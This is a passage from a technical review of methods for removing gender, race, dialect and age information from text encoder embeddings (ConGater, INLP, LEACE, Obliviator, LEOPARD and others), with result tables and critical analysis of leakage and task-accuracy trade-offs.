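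The formula also limits how much a partial setting can shrink a coordinate. At ω = 0.5, no gate value can fall below 1 − 0.585 = 0.415, so a coordinate that the full gate would shut off still keeps over 40% of its size.

### Training with the gate off and on

Training alternates between two settings of ω.

1. Set ω = 0 and update the task parameters on the task loss alone. In these experiments, they include the whole encoder.
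2. Set ω = 1, freeze the task parameters, and update the gate network on the task loss plus λ times the removal loss.

As with ModDiffy, the two steps can alternate throughout training (parallel training), or the second step can begin after the model has learned the task (post-hoc training). For classification, Masoudian and colleagues trained in parallel for 15 epochs, with five adversaries behind a gradient reversal layer and λ = 1.

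They suggest that parallel training indirectly exposes the task head to the removal loss. But in their published algorithm, the task parameters change only while the gate is off, so training the gate cannot affect them. If the head is among those parameters, both schedules should produce the same model at ω = 0, apart from random variation. The schedules would differ in whether the gate learns from an encoder that is still changing, as in parallel training, or from a finished one.

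Neither schedule trains the gate at a strength between 0 and 1. This keeps training compute low, since one run covers the whole range, but the objective does not ensure that a setting such as ω = 0.5 removes half the leakage or preserves task accuracy.

### How shrinking coordinates could hide an attribute

It isn't obvious that multiplying coordinates by positive numbers removes anything. Masoudian and colleagues do not examine this, so the following argument rests only on the formulas above.

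If the last gate applied the same values to every text, it would remove no information about gender. A sigmoid is never exactly 0, so a probe could undo the gate by dividing each of its input weights by the matching gate value, and the best possible probe would score the same as before. Any real drop in leakage must therefore come from gates that vary with the text or from the effect of lower gates on later blocks. A drop in the probe's score could also mean that the probe failed to detect information that is still in the embeddings.

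Gates that vary with the text can remove information completely. If a coordinate is 1 for women and 2 for men, multiplying it by a gate of 0.8 for women and 0.4 for men gives 0.8 for everyone. The gate network has to detect gender to do this, so its input vector and the gate values still reveal gender. An organisation that wants privacy could share only the gated output.

The same example shows why the effect of partial strength is uncertain. At ω = 0.5, the two gate values become 0.88 and 0.65, so the coordinate is 0.88 for women and 1.30 for men. A probe trained on these embeddings would separate the groups perfectly. In real embeddings the groups overlap, so leakage can fall more gradually, but not necessarily in proportion to the change in ω.

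Gates in lower layers can also have an effect even if their values are the same for every text, because the blocks above them are nonlinear and learned the task from ungated vectors. When some coordinates shrink, these blocks attend to different words and may discard information they would otherwise pass on.

The probe's training may also limit what it can recover. On PAN16, 160,000 training tweets in batches of 64 give 75,000 steps over 30 epochs. With the listed learning rate of 0.0001 and an Adam-type optimiser, each step changes a weight by roughly 0.0001 at most, so a weight can change by about 7.5 in total, or less if the rate decays. If a gate has shrunk a coordinate a thousandfold, the probe needs weights a thousand times larger to use it, and training might not produce them.

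Two simple tests could separate these explanations. The first would rescale every coordinate to the same variance before training the probe, so that small coordinates are no longer harder for it to use. The second would replace each gate with its average over all texts. If leakage stayed low, variation in the gates from text to text could not be the main cause of the low leakage.

### Results on BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base

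Masoudian and colleagues compared ConGater at ω = 1 with full fine-tuning and with adapters, each with and without an adversary. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the average balanced accuracy of five probes, over three trained models. Chance is 20% for the age probes and 50% for the others.

| Encoder | Training | BIOS, gender | FDCL18, dialect | PAN16, gender | PAN16, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
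| BERT-Base | Full fine-tuning | 84.6 / 67.3 | 81.0 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 69.6 | 93.6 / 42.3 |
| BERT-Base | Adapters | 84.3 / 67.0 | 80.0 / 93.3 | 92.4 / 70.7 | 92.4 / 42.4 |
| BERT-Base | Full, adversary | 84.0 / 60.8 | 81.0 / 84.4 | 92.4 / 59.8 | 92.4 / 31.3 |
| BERT-Base | Adapters, adversary | 84.2 / 61.9 | 79.8 / 75.6 | 92.2 / 54.2 | 92.1 / 21.7 |
| BERT-Base | ConGater | 85.0 / 58.7 | 81.0 / 67.5 | 93.8 / 55.3 | 93.8 / 21.3 |
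| RoBERTa-Base | Full fine-tuning | 84.5 / 66.2 | 80.6 / 93.2 | 98.5 / 63.6 | 98.5 / 22.7 |
| RoBERTa-Base | Adapters | 84.3 / 67.3 | 80.0 / 94.0 | 98.2 / 62.8 | 98.1 / 31.9 |
| RoBERTa-Base | Full, adversary | 84.1 / 61.6 | 80.5 / 83.6 | 98.2 / 52.0 | 98.2 / 24.1 |
| RoBERTa-Base | Adapters, adversary | 84.0 / 62.9 | 80.0 / 79.7 | 98.1 / 53.7 | 98.0 / 22.3 |
| RoBERTa-Base | ConGater | 84.8 / 61.4 | 81.4 / 73.9 | 98.4 / 55.4 | 98.4 / 22.2 |

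ConGater's task accuracy was never more than 0.1 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning, and was sometimes slightly higher. Part of the reason may be that the gates also train on the task loss and so add capacity to an encoder already trained on the task. Training gates on the task loss alone would show how much this contributes. The comparison with adapters is also uneven. A gate network has as many parameters as an adapter, but ConGater uses a fully fine-tuned encoder, while the adapters were trained on the task with the encoder frozen.

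The next table shows the share of leakage left after removal, which varied between attributes. The baseline is full fine-tuning without an adversary, except for the adapters, which are compared with adapters without an adversary.

| Encoder | Training | BIOS, gender | FDCL18, dialect | PAN16, gender | PAN16, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Full, adversary | 62% | 80% | 50% | 51% |
| BERT-Base | Adapters, adversary | 70% | 59% | 20% | 8% |
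| BERT-Base | ConGater | 50% | 41% | 27% | 6% |
| RoBERTa-Base | Full, adversary | 72% | 78% | 15% | – |
| RoBERTa-Base | Adapters, adversary | 75% | 68% | 29% | 19% |
| RoBERTa-Base | ConGater | 70% | 55% | 40% | – |

On BERT-Base, ConGater left half of the gender leakage in biographies but only about 6% of the age leakage in tweets. The age figure may understate the remaining leakage, because a probe's score can miss information about the smallest age groups. Two cells for age on RoBERTa-Base are empty because the fine-tuned encoder scored only 2.7 points above chance without any removal.

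Masoudian and colleagues state that ConGater's embeddings contain less attribute information than those of the fine-tuned baselines on every dataset and encoder, but their figures show an exception for gender on PAN16. There, adversarial fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Base reduced the probes' score to 52.0%, against 55.4% for ConGater, and adversarial adapters also did better than ConGater on both encoders. ConGater clearly beats the baselines on dialect with both encoders and on biographies with BERT-Base. In the other three comparisons, its lead over the best baseline is at most 0.4 points, within the variation between runs.

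The baselines did not include DAM or ModDiffy, although both come from the same research group. In Hauzenberger and colleagues' experiments, parallel ModDiffy left only 22% of the gender leakage on BIOS, even when measured by the best of five probes. The order is reversed for age on PAN16, with probe scores of 30.1% for ModDiffy and 21.3% for ConGater. Gates have the distinctive advantage of adjustable strength, but these scores, which are only roughly comparable between the two studies, give no reason to think that gates generally remove more than subnetworks.

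### What happens between 0 and 1

To test that advantage, Masoudian and colleagues evaluated each trained model at a series of ω values, training new probes at each one. On BERT-Base, probe accuracy fell steadily for all four attributes, reaching its lowest point at ω = 1, while task accuracy changed little. RoBERTa-Base showed the same pattern. The gates had never been trained at these settings, so the smooth decline is not a consequence of the objective.

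The intermediate settings can also be trained directly. In *You Only Debias Once*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave one network two sets of weights, θ₁ for accuracy and θ₂ for fairness. For every batch they drew a random number α between 0 and 1, ran the network with the weights (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, and minimised the task loss plus α times the difference between the groups' average predictions. This trained each setting on its own trade-off between accuracy and fairness. On census tables and photographs of faces, the trade-off curves mostly matched those of 20 separately trained models. Training took 36% longer on average than training one fixed model, and the two sets of weights doubled the memory needed. Nobody appears to have tried the equivalent for ConGater, drawing ω at random in the second training step. Han, Chen and colleagues did not test text or train probes, so their results don't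 show whether random draws would lower ConGater's leakage at partial strength.

Many predictions change even when average accuracy stays stable, and the number of changed predictions rises steadily with ω. Masoudian and colleagues describe a female physician whom the model labels a nurse at ω = 0 and a physician at higher settings. The model labels another female physician, whose biography describes experience in internal medicine and botox treatments, correctly at first but as a nurse once removal is strong. It classifies a male professor correctly only while removal is weak.

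They argue that such curves make the model more interpretable, because a user can see how gender affects a decision. But a gate trained to hide gender also alters other information, so a prediction can flip for reasons unrelated to gender. Their interpretation therefore needs a control, such as gates trained against randomly shuffled gender labels, which would show how many predictions flip anyway.

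Masoudian and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty as the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and on BERT-Base it generally rose with ω. For tweets labelled African American, it was much lower at ω = 0 than at ω = 1, where it was close to the level for tweets labelled White American. One possible cause, largely unrelated to dialect, is that gates shrink the embedding, so a linear task head produces smaller scores and flatter probabilities. With two classes, for example, scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88%, and halving the scores lowers it to 73%.

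### Several attributes at once

For two attributes, Masoudian and colleagues multiply the two gates, so the next block receives *u_j* · *g_j*(gender) · *g_j*(age), and each gate keeps its own ω. They tested this on PAN16 with BERT-Mini only and call the results preliminary. Raising the two ω values lowered leakage while preserving task accuracy. The two values aren't independent controls, because changing one also changed the probe score for the other attribute, as happened with DAM and ModDiffy. Both kinds of leakage were lowest in combinations such as ω = 1 for age and 0.1 for gender, which suggests that the gender gate removed little more once the age gate was fully active.

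Cui and colleagues let the input set the strengths instead. In their recommender, built on a Llama language model with 1 billion parameters, a gate uses the user's prompt to compute a weight α_k for each attribute's projection *P_k*, then outputs

*u* − Σ_k α_k · (*u* − *P_k u*).

A weight of 0 leaves attribute *k* unchanged, and a weight of 1 applies its projection in full. Because the weights add up to 1, three attributes have an average weight of one third, while a single attribute would always have a weight of 1. This may explain why removing three attributes reduced accuracy less than removing one. A second gate, with values between 0 and 1, controls the small modules that recover accuracy.

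Cui and colleagues interpret a large weight as a sign that the attribute still leaks. But they train the gates only on the recommendation loss, which is lowest for the mixture that harms recommendations least, regardless of which attribute leaks most. The only direct check on leakage is a probe at the end of each epoch, which triggers a new projection if its score exceeds a threshold.

Gates can also respond to what a model has just written. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, select neurons in a chat model that contribute to biased answers and multiply their activations by σ(α*S* + β*C*). *S* scores the bias in the current turn of the conversation, and *C* scores how far biased concepts persist from earlier turns. The gate is meant to suppress the neurons only when bias appears and restore them afterwards. But with the paper's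 settings, α = 1 and β = 0.8, the published formula gives 0.5 when both scores are 0 and 0.86 when both are 1, so it seems to suppress the neurons less as bias increases. The software may use the opposite sign. Nadeem and colleagues evaluate the method by the bias in the model's answers, not by what a probe could recover from its embeddings.

### Effect on unequal decisions

When Masoudian and colleagues measured the true-positive-rate gap on BERT-Base, the average gap on BIOS and FDCL18 narrowed only slightly as ω rose.

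Two features of the experiment made a large improvement unlikely. At full strength, the gates left half of the gender leakage on BIOS and two-fifths of the dialect leakage on FDCL18. Masoudian and colleagues had also balanced the groups within each task class of the training data. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, this kind of resampling narrowed the gap by itself. The gated models may therefore have started with smaller gaps than usual, leaving the gates less to correct.

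### Neutral search results

The last experiment applies gates to a search engine, with a different goal. Masoudian and colleagues used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to rank passages from a collection of 8.8 million for 215 queries in which a preference for either gender would be undesirable. Each passage has a neutrality score based on the gendered words it contains. The model gives the candidate passages scores *ŝ*, and training minimises

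KL(softmax(*y*) ‖ softmax(*ŝ*)) + λ · KL(softmax(*ŝ*) ‖ softmax(*n*)),

where *y* holds the relevance labels and *n* the neutrality scores. The first term rewards ranking relevant passages highly and the second rewards ranking neutral ones highly. There is no adversary.

They trained the gates once, post hoc, with λ = 20, but had to train a new model for each λ for the baselines. Ranking quality is the mean reciprocal rank, where a query scores 1 if the first relevant passage comes first, ½ if it comes second, and 0 if none is in the top ten. Neutrality is measured over the top ten passages, relative to the best achievable, so its maximum is 1.

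| Model | Setting | Ranking quality | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | λ = 0 | 0.234 | 0.904 |
| Full fine-tuning | λ = 5 | 0.183 | 0.943 |
| Full fine-tuning | λ = 10 | 0.142 | 0.955 |
| Full fine-tuning | λ = 20 | 0.079 | 0.972 |
| Adapters | λ = 0 | 0.230 | 0.898 |
| Adapters | λ = 20 | 0.023 | 0.965 |
| ConGater | ω = 0 | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| ConGater | ω = 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.917 |
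| ConGater | ω = 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| ConGater | ω = 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |

ConGater's ranking quality was more than twice that of full fine-tuning (0.168 against 0.079) at nearly equal neutrality (0.970 and 0.972). At a neutrality of about 0.94, ConGater scored 0.208 and full fine-tuning 0.183. With 215 queries, the sampling error of each score could be nearly 0.03, so chance could explain the smaller gap but is unlikely to explain the larger one.

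Control over the trade-off is continuous, but the table shows that it is not linear, contrary to Masoudian and colleagues' description. Raising ω from 0 to 0.4 lowers ranking quality by 0.007 and raises neutrality by 0.014. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 lowers ranking quality by 0.040 and raises neutrality by 0.028, so the last fifth of the range accounts for about 60% of the total loss in ranking quality. Setting ω to 0.8 keeps most of the ranking quality and achieves a little over half of the neutrality gain.

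Part of the drop in accuracy follows from the goal, because the training loss demotes a relevant passage if it contains gendered words. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, found another possible cause inside the encoders. They swapped internal activations between male, female and neutral versions of documents and measured how much the relevance score changed. In two DistilBERT models, a few attention heads in the last two layers carried most of the effect of gendered wording. These heads also attended to document words that matched the query.

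Disabling those heads reduced the score differences between wordings overall. It did not help where the scores of neutral and gendered wordings differed most. In those cases the neutral word often appeared in the query itself, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?". If gender and word matching also overlap in Masoudian and colleagues' model, gates that suppress gender in the late layers would also weaken word matching. Chen and colleagues did not measure ranking quality after disabling the heads, so they have not shown how much of it is lost because of this overlap.

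In *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) built a ranking model whose strength setting needs no removal training. A Backpack model gives every word several fixed "sense" vectors and represents a text as a weighted sum of them. They found the two senses in which pairs such as "he" and "she" point in the most opposite directions, then multiplied those senses by a factor *m* when ranking. This factor can't simply be divided out afterwards, as a fixed gate on a finished embedding can, because the shrunken senses are added to all the others.

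Lowering *m* from 1 to 0.5 reduced ranking quality from 0.334 to 0.325. The average imbalance between female and male words in the top ten results fell by about a sixth, from 0.064 to 0.053. Both drops were small, and opposite imbalances in different queries can cancel out in that average. Afzali and colleagues used more queries than Masoudian and colleagues and a different measure of bias, so the two trade-offs can't be compared directly.

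## Removal without an adversary

An encoder can defeat its adversary without removing any information. Several methods therefore drop the adversary and penalise a quantity computed directly from the embeddings, such as the distance between the groups' average embeddings. Most leave the encoder unchanged and learn a separate function that edits its embeddings, so they also work on encoders that cannot be retrained.

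### Linear erasure

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embedding *e*, then deletes the direction of the classifier's weight vector *w*:

*e* ← *e* − (*w*ᵀ*e* / *w*ᵀ*w*) · *w*.

That classifier now gives every text the same score. A new classifier may still succeed by using another direction, so INLP trains one, deletes its direction, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing the largest group. For BERT embeddings of the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the root-mean-square gap in true-positive rates fell from 18.4 to 9.5 points.

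Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that the repetition is unnecessary. They proved that a linear classifier can't reduce its cross-entropy below that of a constant guess if, and only if, all groups have the same average embedding. The same holds for every other convex loss. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), equalises the averages with the smallest possible edit, measured by mean squared distance. For two groups its formula reduces to

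*r*(*e*) = *e* − [ *d*ᵀΣ⁺(*e* − μ) / *d*ᵀΣ⁺*d* ] · *d*,

where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages, μ is the overall average and Σ⁺ is the (pseudo)inverse of the embeddings' covariance matrix. The fraction in brackets is a linear estimate of the text's group, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of *d*. For a binary attribute, it therefore removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's vectors, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP deleted 360 and still left a linear classifier above chance.

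On the biographies, LEACE lowered occupation accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3% and cut the true-positive gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points. But refitting the occupation classifier on the edited embeddings brought the gap back to 15.8 points, probably because LEACE equalises the male and female averages over the whole dataset and not within each occupation. A new classifier can therefore still use differences between male and female surgeons, for example. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained each INLP classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation.

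Neither method protects against nonlinear probes. In the earlier example of two coordinates whose signs match only for women, the groups' averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same weakness when they applied INLP to GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer scored 85.0%. Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, scored at chance on the same vectors, so testing with a single nonlinear probe is not enough either.

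LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover every use of a linear score. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for all men, +1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy learns nothing from it. Yet with equal numbers of men and women, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of them correctly. INLP's stopping rule is based on accuracy, so "linearly guarded" means something slightly different for each method.

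Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is computationally intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. The nonlinear methods below aim only to make the dependence too weak for strong probes to find.

### Measuring dependence with HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether texts with similar embeddings also tend to have similar attributes. For *n* texts, let *K* be the *n* × *n* table of similarities between their embeddings and *L* the corresponding table for their attributes. The usual estimate is

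HSIC = (1/*n*²) · trace(*KHLH*), with *H* = *I* − (1/*n*)**11**ᵀ.

Multiplying by *H* on both sides subtracts the row and column averages from a table. The trace then multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. With Gaussian kernels as the similarity measure, the true HSIC is 0 only if the embedding and the attribute are independent.

The sign example has four equally common embeddings, two for each gender. If *L* contains 1 for pairs of the same gender and 0 for other pairs, and *K* uses the same Gaussian kernel as before, HSIC is 0.05, so it detects the pattern that LEACE misses. If *K* contained ordinary dot products, HSIC would be 0, because it would compare only the average embeddings of the two genders.

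For two groups, HSIC is closely related to the distribution-matching loss, MMD, that Hauzenberger and colleagues used in ModDiffy. If one group makes up a share *p* of the texts, then with the same kernels

HSIC = 2*p*²(1 − *p*)² · MMD².

With equal groups, HSIC is an eighth of MMD², so the MMD² of 0.40 calculated earlier corresponds to an HSIC of 0.05. For gender, minimising HSIC is essentially the same objective as minimising MMD². The newer methods differ from earlier ones in how they preserve other information and how many texts they compare at once. ModDiffy used batches of 64 tweets, while the newer methods typically use thousands of texts, which makes the estimate much less noisy. A full similarity table for 16,384 texts has 268 million entries, so some methods approximate the kernel with random features.

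### Obliviator

Obliviator, the method introduced in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), uses HSIC both to remove the attribute and to preserve everything else. It edits the embeddings over several rounds, each with two steps. Let *e*₀ be the original embedding and *e_i* the version that enters round *i*.

1. A small network with one hidden layer turns *e_i* into a new vector *r*. Its training minimises HSIC(*r*, *z*) − τ₁ · HSIC(*r*, *e*₀) − τ₂ · HSIC(*r*, *e_i*) − τ₃ · HSIC(*r*, *y*), where *z* is the attribute and *y* the task label. The first term removes the attribute and the others reward *r* for staying related to the original embedding, the current one and the task.
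2. With the network fixed, Obliviator looks for smooth functions of *r* that vary as strongly as possible with *e*₀, *e_i* and *y* but have no covariance with *z*. This is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves directly. The values of the best functions become *e*_{i+1}, usually a shorter vector.

Without task labels, both steps omit *y*, so the original embedding has to represent everything worth keeping, including details the task doesn't need. With labels, the task gets most of the weight. On the biographies, Akbari and colleagues set τ₃ to 4, τ₁ to 0.02 and τ₂ to 0.05. They keep the two small terms because some task information may be easier to detect in the embedding than through the labels.

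The second step matters for more than efficiency. When Akbari and colleagues trained a network on the first step alone, gender accuracy fell, then levelled off above chance. With a deeper network, their neural probes scored at chance, but a support vector machine still recovered the attribute with about 80% accuracy. The neural probes also succeeded after the second step had shortened the vectors, so the information had been there all along in a form that was hard for those probes to learn.

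The main results for Obliviator report the best score from ten probes: three neural networks and seven support vector machines. On fine-tuned BERT with task labels, the best probe scored at chance after Obliviator. After the best earlier method, it still scored 12 points above chance for race in the mention task, 13 for race in the sentiment task and 14 for gender on the biographies. On frozen BERT without task labels, Obliviator again reduced the score to chance, while the best earlier method left it 12, 9 and 8 points above. The methods compared with Obliviator included INLP and, for fine-tuned BERT, Adversarial Scrubbing.

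With task labels, removing race from the tweets reduced task accuracy only slightly. Without them, task accuracy on frozen BERT fell more noticeably. On fine-tuned BERT with labels, lowering gender-prediction accuracy on the biographies from 99.4% to 63% took about five minutes, and the last nine points took another hour and a half.

"Chance" here means the share of the largest group, because the probes are scored by ordinary accuracy. It is 50% for race in the mention task, 53.7% for gender on the biographies and 63.1% for race in the sentiment task. When the groups are unequal, more information can remain in the embeddings even though a probe scores at chance, so the sentiment result is weaker evidence of removal than the mention result.

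### What Obliviator did to the decisions

Akbari and colleagues measured inequality in the task head's decisions in two ways, by the true-positive gap and by *demographic parity*. Demographic parity is the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a given answer, averaged over all answers. Complete removal would bring it to 0.

| Frozen BERT | Parity difference, before and after | True-positive gap, before and after |
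|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 2.0, 1.5 | 15.7, 4.6 |
| Mentions, race | 21.9, 0.6 | 21.1, 4.2 |

All figures are in percentage points. Both measures improved on both datasets, and on the biographies the true-positive gap narrowed more than with INLP or LEACE.

The parity difference on the biographies looks small only because it is an average over 28 occupations. The differences sum to about 57 points before removal and 41 after. Half of the sum after removal, 0.21, is the total variation distance between the occupations predicted for men and for women. Someone who saw only the predicted occupation could therefore guess gender with a balanced accuracy of ½ + ½ · 0.21, or about 60%, which is incompatible with complete removal. Either these fairness figures come from a stage before removal was complete, or the probes missed information that the occupation classifier used.

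In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues removed race from DeepMoji's embeddings of tweets in which sentiment and dialect were balanced. When removal had reduced the race probe's accuracy to 75%, the true-positive gap had narrowed from 13.6 to 10.3 points and the parity difference from 10.8 to 6.7. Further removal, which reduced the probe's accuracy to 55%, narrowed the true-positive gap only to 9.1 points but cut the parity difference to 2.4. Sentiment accuracy dropped by less than a point in total.

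### The conditional autoencoder

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham keep the HSIC penalty but preserve information in another way. An encoder network compresses the embedding *e* into a vector *r* of 512 numbers. A decoder network *g* then receives *r* together with the attribute *z* and tries to reconstruct *e*. Training minimises

‖*e* − *g*(*r*, *z*)‖² + λ · HSIC(*r*, *z*),

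averaged over the texts. The decoder gets the attribute for free, so *r* gains nothing by storing it. Everything else that the decoder needs has to pass through *r*. After training, *r* serves as the cleaned embedding. The method uses no task labels.

They object to Obliviator's approach because a high HSIC between *r* and *e* doesn't guarantee that *r* retains much information. Multiplying *r* by a tiny number changes its HSIC but loses no information, since dividing by the same number recovers *r*. Obliviator normalises its vectors to limit this effect, but HSIC still favours information that suits the chosen kernel. Reconstruction error measures the lost information more directly.

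Simai and colleagues support the design with a theorem. Suppose that the attribute *z* and some remaining content *u* together determine the embedding, *e* = *f*(*u*, *z*), and that different combinations never give the same embedding. Suppose also that *u* is independent of *z*. If the decoder reconstructs *e* perfectly and *r* is independent of *z*, then

*I*(*e*; *r*) = *H*(*e*|*z*) = *H*(*u*).

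The vector *r* retains all the remaining content, and no other vector computed from *e* and independent of *z* could retain more. Because *r* is a function of *e* and independent of *z*, its information about *e* equals *H*(*e*|*z*) − *H*(*e*|*r*, *z*), and perfect reconstruction makes the second term 0.

The theorem shows that removing the attribute loses no other information if reconstruction is perfect. It assumes that *r* and *z* are independent, so it doesn't show that training achieves removal. The assumption about *u* is also unrealistic for biographies, because occupation is part of the content worth keeping but is correlated with gender.

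To see what happens when the assumption fails, Simai and colleagues generated artificial data in which three numbers made up the remaining content and the attribute depended on the first. They varied the strength of that dependence from none to complete. Probes on *r* stayed at chance throughout. As the dependence grew, the first number became gradually harder to recover, while the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable.

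On frozen BERT embeddings of the biographies, the autoencoder kept occupation accuracy at about 74% when the gender probe scored about 56%. At the same probe score, Obliviator kept occupation accuracy at about 56% without task labels and 61% with them. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for every method, so all three accuracy figures may be somewhat optimistic. On DIAL, the autoencoder clearly beat Obliviator without labels. It roughly matched Obliviator with labels on the mention task and beat it on the sentiment task when little leakage remained.

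Removal was not complete, however. In the mention task, where chance is 50%, a neural probe scored 52.9%, but a classifier that looked up the most similar embeddings scored 57.3%. Simai and colleagues also tested independence directly, by checking whether HSIC was higher than with shuffled race labels. They never found a significant dependence with 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 they found it in 13 of 20 samples for the mention task and 10 of 20 for sentiment, where about one false positive in 20 would be expected. An attacker with enough labelled data could probably still learn something about race.

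The sentiment decisions also became more equal. At a parity difference of about 3 points, sentiment accuracy was 69% with the autoencoder's vectors, compared with about 60% for Obliviator without labels and 67% with them. Simai and colleagues nonetheless warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness, because the attribute can be entangled with content needed for the task.

### LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, combines a nonlinear measure of dependence with a linear edit. It multiplies each embedding by *P* = *UU*ᵀ, an orthogonal projection that keeps *r* dimensions and deletes the rest. Training chooses *U* to minimise the MMD between the groups' projected embeddings, plus a penalty that keeps the columns of *U* orthonormal. The rank *r* sets the strength of removal. The projection doesn't change distances within the space it keeps.

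MMD training alone did poorly at removing strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also tried a cascaded version, which first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE and then trains the projection on what is left. At the same rank, this version hid the attribute better than MMD training alone.

The table below shows results for removing gender from frozen BERT embeddings of the biographies. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods that train a network to spread out the embeddings within each group. The first five rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the last three come from Simai and colleagues.

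| Method | Gender probe | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded, rank 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded, rank 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, no task labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, task labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

Even at rank 150, LEOPARD deletes 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions, compared with one for LEACE. Saillenfest and Lemberger identify this loss as the weakness of a linear edit, because a projection can hide a nonlinearly encoded attribute only by discarding a large part of the space. On the DIAL tweets, LEOPARD did no better than FaRM or KRaM.

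The rank-50 result also shows that a probe can understate leakage. The probe scored 54.1%, within a point of what always guessing "man" would score. But the parity differences for an occupation classifier trained on the same vectors add up to 29 points, which is enough to guess gender from the predicted occupation with about 57% balanced accuracy.

### How to read a trade-off curve

Researchers plot task accuracy against leakage at several removal strengths, because a single pair of scores can't show whether a method is better or has merely removed less. The probe's accuracy is usually on the horizontal axis and task accuracy on the vertical one. The untouched embedding sits at the upper right, and stronger removal moves the point left and usually down. The best result is the upper left corner, with full task accuracy and a probe at chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger plot description length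 instead of probe accuracy. Description length rises as the attribute becomes harder to find, so their best results are at the upper right.

The fairest way to compare two methods is by their task accuracy at the same leakage. If a method's curve ends with leakage 10 points above chance, it doesn't show how much task accuracy would be lost by reducing leakage further. Task accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. About 30% of the biographies belong to professors, so answering "professor" every time would score about 30%. The original embeddings beat that baseline by 50 points, of which the autoencoder keeps 44 and Obliviator without labels keeps 26.

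The points on Obliviator's curve are successive rounds of one run, the autoencoder's are separate models trained with different values of λ, and LEOPARD's are projections of different rank. The choice of probe matters more, because a stronger probe moves every point to the right. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a standard scikit-learn network, while Simai and colleagues used one with five hidden layers. The table therefore can't show whether LEOPARD at rank 150 is better than Obliviator. When Simai and colleagues tested LEOPARD with their own probes, it fell below the autoencoder's curve.

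### Variance regularisation without attribute labels

All the methods described so far need gender or race labels for each training text. *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs no such labels. While adapters learn the task, an extra loss pulls each embedding towards the centre of its task class, for example the average embedding of all nurses. If the embeddings of male and female nurses all lie close to that centre, they can differ only slightly by gender or any other trait.

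The loss is *L*_task + λ · *L*_distance + *L*_centre. The second term, weighted by λ = 0.1, sums the distances between the embeddings and their class centres. The third trains the task head to classify the centres correctly. Because a batch may contain few examples of a class, each centre is a running average that gives its previous value 30% of the weight. Without the third term and the running average, occupation accuracy on BIOS dropped to 80.2%.

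The table shows task accuracy, then the probes' balanced accuracy, for adapters in BERT-Base.

| Training | BIOS, gender | FDCL18, dialect | PAN16, gender | PAN16, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 84.3 / 67.0 | 80.0 / 93.3 | 92.4 / 70.7 | 92.4 / 42.4 |
| Adversary | 84.2 / 61.9 | 79.8 / 75.6 | 92.2 / 54.2 | 92.1 / 21.7 |
| MMD | 84.4 / 65.3 | 80.1 / 81.0 | 91.4 / 67.4 | 92.0 / 36.8 |
| Variance regularisation | 84.0 / 59.2 | 81.7 / 66.7 | 91.3 / 54.4 | 91.3 / 21.9 |

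Variance regularisation removed more gender information on BIOS and more dialect information on FDCL18 than the adversary did. On PAN16 it removed nearly as much gender and age information as the adversary, and lowered task accuracy by about one point. It was about as effective as ConGater, with probe scores on BERT-Base within a point of ConGater's in all four columns. The two studies report identical baselines, so this comparison is probably sound.

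The mechanism cannot remove what the class itself reveals about a person, because even an embedding exactly on its class centre would still reveal the class. This may be why more gender leakage remained on the biographies, which have 28 occupations, than on PAN16, where the task has only two classes. An embedding on its class centre would also be of little use for any other task, whereas the autoencoder is designed to keep everything except the attribute.

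### Why the frozen results are on a different scale

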